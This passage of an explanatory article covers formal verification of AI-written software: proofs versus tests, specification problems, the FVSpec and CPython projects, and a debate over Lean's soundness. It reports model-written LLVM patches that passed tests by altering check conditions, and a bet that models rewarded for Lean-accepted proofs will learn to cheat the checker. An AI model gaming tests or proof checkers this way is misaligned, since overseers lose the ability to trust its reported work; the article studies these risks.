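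Passing tests does not guarantee that a repair is correct either. For *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), a maintainer of the compiler project LLVM reviewed model-written patches that had passed every test and found invalid ones from every model. Some made a failing check pass by changing its condition.

Benchify's approach is still defensible for narrow faults. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found no clear winner between general models and specialised tools for correcting type errors, though the models it tested are now old. Benchify's price advantage has shrunk. In Wynter's experiment, the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed and edited a whole proposed change for an average of $0.06. That is well below the $0.20 Benchify gave for a single fix by a language model, but still three times Benchify's own price.

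## What does von Hippel think a full proof adds, and what can it miss?

Von Hippel thinks a full proof gives certainty about every input, which testing can almost never provide. But a proof is about a formal version of the program and a written specification, and either can be wrong. He now expects language models to make proofs much easier to produce, and thinks the hard part will be writing down what the software should do.

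### From impractical to cheap

In March 2025, Benchify's essay on lightweight formal methods called full formal methods generally impractical for production teams. Less than a year later, von Hippel was arguing for full proof, because models had begun to write the proofs. In *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*, he says that Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, had proved difficult theorems for him in information theory, linear algebra and group theory. He expects a future in which "proofs are cheap".

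Those were mathematical theorems, and in March 2026 he and his co-authors warned that skill in mathematics might not carry over to software. A mathematical theorem is usually short but can take great ingenuity to prove. In software, the theorem is enormous because it describes a whole codebase, though the proof mostly consists of elementary steps. Programmers also keep changing what they want, and each change can break the proof, so it matters how fast a model can repair it. In July von Hippel predicted that software would build itself, with the agent as part of the program. Such a program would keep changing, so its proofs would need constant updating.

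The prediction about cost has held up well so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written by researchers at Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, or about 1.5 million per library. Nobody can read that much, so confidence in the result has to come from the proof checker and the choice of properties.

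Von Hippel concedes in *Proofs, Not Prayers* that even cheap proofs cost more than no proofs. The March essay describes a hypothetical manager at a four-person startup who sees no point in paying to prevent a security hole that might matter in a year. Von Hippel and his coauthors hope that specifications will pay for themselves sooner, by helping agents plan their work and by serving as documentation that can't go out of date unnoticed. They call this a "pet theory" and give no measurements.

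### P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

Von Hippel wants models to do **secure program synthesis**, which means generating a program together with a security specification and a proof that the program meets it. He and his co-authors write the goal as

$$P \vdash (S \models \varphi).$$

$S$ is the software, and $\varphi$ (phi) is the specification. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", so $S \models \varphi$ is the claim that the software meets its specification. $P$ is the proof, and $\vdash$ means "proves". (Logicians usually put assumptions to the left of $\vdash$, not the proof itself, so this is informal notation.)

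For a function that takes an input $x$ and returns $S(x)$, the claim $S \models \varphi$ means that

$$\varphi(x, S(x)) \text{ holds for every valid } x.$$

For sorting, $\varphi$ consists of the two properties from earlier, order and matching counts. Testing establishes them only for the inputs tried, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, while a proof, such as the induction for insertion sort, establishes them for every list.

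The other advantage is that nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. The checker applies the same rules regardless of who wrote $P$, so an unreliable model can write both the program and the proof. A person needs to review only $\varphi$, which saves a lot of work if $\varphi$ is short.

Some useful properties are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle them for every program. The standard example is whether a program eventually finishes, and undecidability is one reason ordinary compilers don't guarantee that a program will finish. Von Hippel says a model can instead look for a proof about a single program. It may not find one, but that wouldn't show the program is wrong.

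"Secure" has no mathematical meaning until someone decides which behaviours they want. The authors also think that security and correctness are equivalent, because attackers combine small unintended behaviours that each look harmless. If they are right, a short list of security properties will rarely be enough, and $\varphi$ will be much longer than a reviewer would like.

### Ways a proof can mislead

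In January 2026, von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, a formal-methods researcher, warned programmers not to assume that code with a proof is good code.

A theorem can be accidentally trivial. Suppose it states that if a sorting function finishes, its output is correctly sorted. A function that loops forever satisfies this theorem, because it never finishes.

The formal model can also differ from the real program. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python program that stores alerts. A new alert replaces any earlier one with the same reference, and a cancellation deletes an alert. An AI agent translated this into a Lean program that only adds alerts to a list. The theorem about the Lean version is true, but it doesn't cover replacement or deletion, where bugs are most likely. Gemini made a similar substitution when it corrected the sorting function von Hippel asked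 it to test.

Even a faithful model of the source code leaves out the compiler and the chip. Rowhammer, an attack that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, works against software with faultless source code. Including the compiler and the chip in the theorem makes it much longer and adds assumptions that someone has to review. A theorem that holds however these lower layers behave is stronger, but many programs are correct only if the layers behave in particular ways.

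A proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process running a compiled program. Such a proof still depends on an accurate model of the processor. Von Hippel's reservation about this approach is that specifications are considerably easier to write for a high-level language, whose types already describe part of what the program should do.

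Another danger is an unwanted axiom, a statement the prover accepts without proof. For example, Lean allows the axiom of choice, which lets a mathematician show that something exists without giving a way to compute it. The resulting proof doesn't help someone who wanted to extract a working algorithm from it.

Finally, the prover may be unsound, meaning it accepts a proof of something false. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so one such bug could let someone "prove" any program correct. Von Hippel and Dougherty produced a proof that 1 + 1 = 3 in the prover ACL2, using a feature that lets users vouch for their own code. For Agda, another prover, they counted 9 open and 74 closed bug reports about proofs of false statements.

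### Testing the model against the program

Tests can reduce the risk that a model and a program differ. Von Hippel and his colleagues used tests for this purpose with GossipSub, a protocol for passing messages between computers in a peer-to-peer network. They wrote a formal model in ACL2 and connected it to the Go software that people run with unit tests and property-based tests.

The property in this kind of test is agreement: given the same input, the model $M$ and the program $S$ should give the same output. The argument then has two parts:

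$$\varphi(x, M(x)) \text{ for every valid } x, \qquad M(x_i) = S(x_i) \text{ for } i = 1, \ldots, n.$$

The first part is a proof, and the second is a finite set of tests. Together they establish $\varphi$ for the real program only on the inputs tested, so the tests can miss a rare disagreement just as they can miss any rare bug.

This has two advantages over testing the program against $\varphi$ directly. Agreement with a detailed model is a demanding property, so testing for it can expose faults that a weak specification would allow. A proof about the model can also establish facts that no test can, such as von Hippel's earlier result that a sender may time out infinitely often.

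Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used the same method on a much larger scale. AI agents copied functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November 2026, a second agent had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered 16 percent of CPython. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

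Von Hippel does not expect proof to replace testing. He argues that companies will keep many systems closed, and that outsiders can still find bugs in those systems by feeding them unusual inputs. He considers this far more realistic than expecting Microsoft to let them formally verify Word.

### Why specification is the bottleneck

The March essay calls specification "the first and biggest problem". A specification may be too narrow, for example if it rules out one kind of attack but overlooks another, or it may rest on false assumptions.

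The essay's main example is Libcrux, a formally verified library of cryptographic code. The firm Symbolic Software examined it and found serious vulnerabilities. According to the essay, the verified properties were narrow and unrelated to the vulnerabilities, so the proofs could be valid even though the library was unsafe to use.

Cryptography and voting are among the easier areas to specify. Most people agree, for example, that every valid ballot should count exactly once. Formal-methods researchers like such systems because the requirements are clear and the software depends on few outside services. Von Hippel guesses that everyday software such as Slack or Apple Notes is harder to verify "by a couple orders of magnitude".

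Von Hippel says Benchify abandoned its formal-methods code reviewer for two reasons. The first is that more than one behavior can be correct, so somebody has to choose. If someone edits the same note on two phones while both are offline, the app could keep the later edit, merge the two, or save both copies when the phones reconnect. The second is that the app depends on a database, a login service and perhaps a payment company, and a full proof needs assumptions about how each of them behaves. These problems are much broader than the unreliable test harnesses that the company blamed in its launch post.

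More capable models can propose specifications, but they can't settle what people want when people disagree. The authors suggest tools that infer properties from code, as Benchify's reviewer did, or that show users examples of a program's behaviour and ask which are acceptable. They also suggest completely specifying some parts of a program, such as credit card handling, and leaving a model free to design the rest. They admit that even screen design can create a security problem.

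### Turning property tests into theorems

Programmers have already written many partial specifications as property-based tests. Von Hippel collected these tests from public Python projects in a dataset called RealPBT, which he said contained 54,000 tests. His collaborators planned to turn them into Lean theorems for AI systems to prove.

They published the result as *FVSpec* in mid-2026. Of the 54,345 tests they collected, only 8,314 were distinct. Nearly three-quarters came from copies of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The team released 7,413 distinct tests and managed to translate 2,623 of them into Lean, some in several versions, for a total of 9,415 challenges.

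A property-based test for sorting tries random lists, while the corresponding theorem covers every list. An AI agent rewrites the function in Lean and states the theorem without proving it. Another AI system then has to prove or disprove it. If the code uses a database or a clock, the agent represents it as an unknown component, and the theorem must hold however that component behaves. This approach cannot work for a property such as "responds within 100 milliseconds".

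The translation introduces the faults that von Hippel and Dougherty had warned about. When the agent could not tell what type of value a function returned, it sometimes chose a type with only one possible value, so the theorem that the function returns that value is true of any function that finishes. The team filtered out these cases, but 41 percent of the challenges still contain a placeholder instead of the function's code, so proving them shows little about the original program.

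Dougherty and colleagues tried Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 on 100 challenges that another model had labelled easy and 100 that it had labelled hard. On average, the three models solved 70 percent of the easy challenges and 49 percent of the hard ones. Much stronger models have come out since. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) presents a tool, based on a similar idea, that turns existing test suites into verification tasks and catches faulty solutions that the tests alone would miss.

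### Testing the specifications themselves

Property-based testing can also find faults in a specification before anyone tries to prove that a program meets it. Ilya Sergey's group at the National University of Singapore tried this on VERINA and CLEVER, two sets of problems for measuring how well AI systems write verified code.

The method starts from an input with a known correct output. The software checks that the specification accepts this output, then generates other outputs and checks that the specification rejects them. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that has to answer whether a list is a sorted list that has been rotated. A draft specification required only that the list have this form whenever the answer is "true". A program that always answers "false" would meet this specification, and the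 test found this flaw at once.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing*, a May 2026 post on its blog Proofs and Intuitions, the group says that this method exposed underspecification in 10 percent of the specifications. In the paper, Feng and colleagues report that only 28 of 350 specifications, or 8 percent, were underspecified, though 34, or about 10 percent, had problems of some kind. Property-based testing found 31 of the 34 problems, and an AI prover helped find the other three. On VERINA, the tests took 9 minutes, while checking the specifications with the prover took about 8 hours.

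The method assumes that each input has only one correct output, which is true of sorting but not of most everyday software. It also depends on the examples. Three of the group's generated specifications were wrong in unusual cases, and the tests missed the errors because no example included such a case. In a keynote to programming-language researchers, Kim (2026) recommends a related combination of proving that a proposed property is correct and testing that the real system has it.

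### Objections and replies

Some readers asked why programmers shouldn't just write their software in Lean. Then there would be no separate model to compare with the program, and the main remaining gap would be the Lean compiler. Von Hippel agreed that this would be much simpler, but he expects most people who code with AI to stay with Python and TypeScript, which AI models handle well and which have far more libraries. Proofs about compiled code make the choice of language matter less, since they can cover programs written in many languages.

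Another reader argued that Lean is vulnerable to cheating only because too little effort has gone into preventing it. Von Hippel agreed, and Lean now has Comparator, a tool that rechecks suspicious proofs in isolation. He still doubts that this will be enough. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, posted later in 2026, he bets $256 that within a year a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. He reasons that companies will reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way learn to cheat.

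His opponent, who develops Lean tools at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects cheating but thinks experts will catch it quickly. Lean can export a proof as plain data, which experts can examine in many ways without running the model's code, and another check will usually catch a trick that gets past the first. An earlier false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, exploited a bug in Lean's core checker, but writing out its faulty definition as ordinary source code produced an error. Von Hippel would also win the bet if the theorem were subtly misstated, so a win would not necessarily show that Lean was unsound.

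A more basic objection is that better tools move the specification problem without solving it. One reader pointed out that formalization splits a question into whether a claim follows from the specification and whether the specification describes the world. A prover can settle only the first. Von Hippel replied that he agreed with everything the reader had written. This is a large concession, but the case for proof still holds wherever people can agree on a specification and check it.

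Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, makes a similar point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program, and reality, and argues that each gap between them causes trouble. If a proof relies on a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. His example is a proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. He also thinks that AI models, with their billions of parameters, are far too large to verify usefully. But he broadly favours using AI to write verified software, so most of his case is against uses of proof that are more ambitious than von Hippel's work on code.

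The last objection is that this research could make AI systems better at programming, including systems that nobody should trust. Von Hippel said this worried him. He expected AI to surpass people at software engineering within two years whatever he did. He was unsure whether it would be any good at formal methods by then, so he thought formal methods were worth pushing for. He added that he might be "disastrously wrong". Claude's proofs about 123 libraries suggest that models are learning formal methods quickly anyway. This weakens his reason for training them to write proofs, but not his reason for working on specifications.
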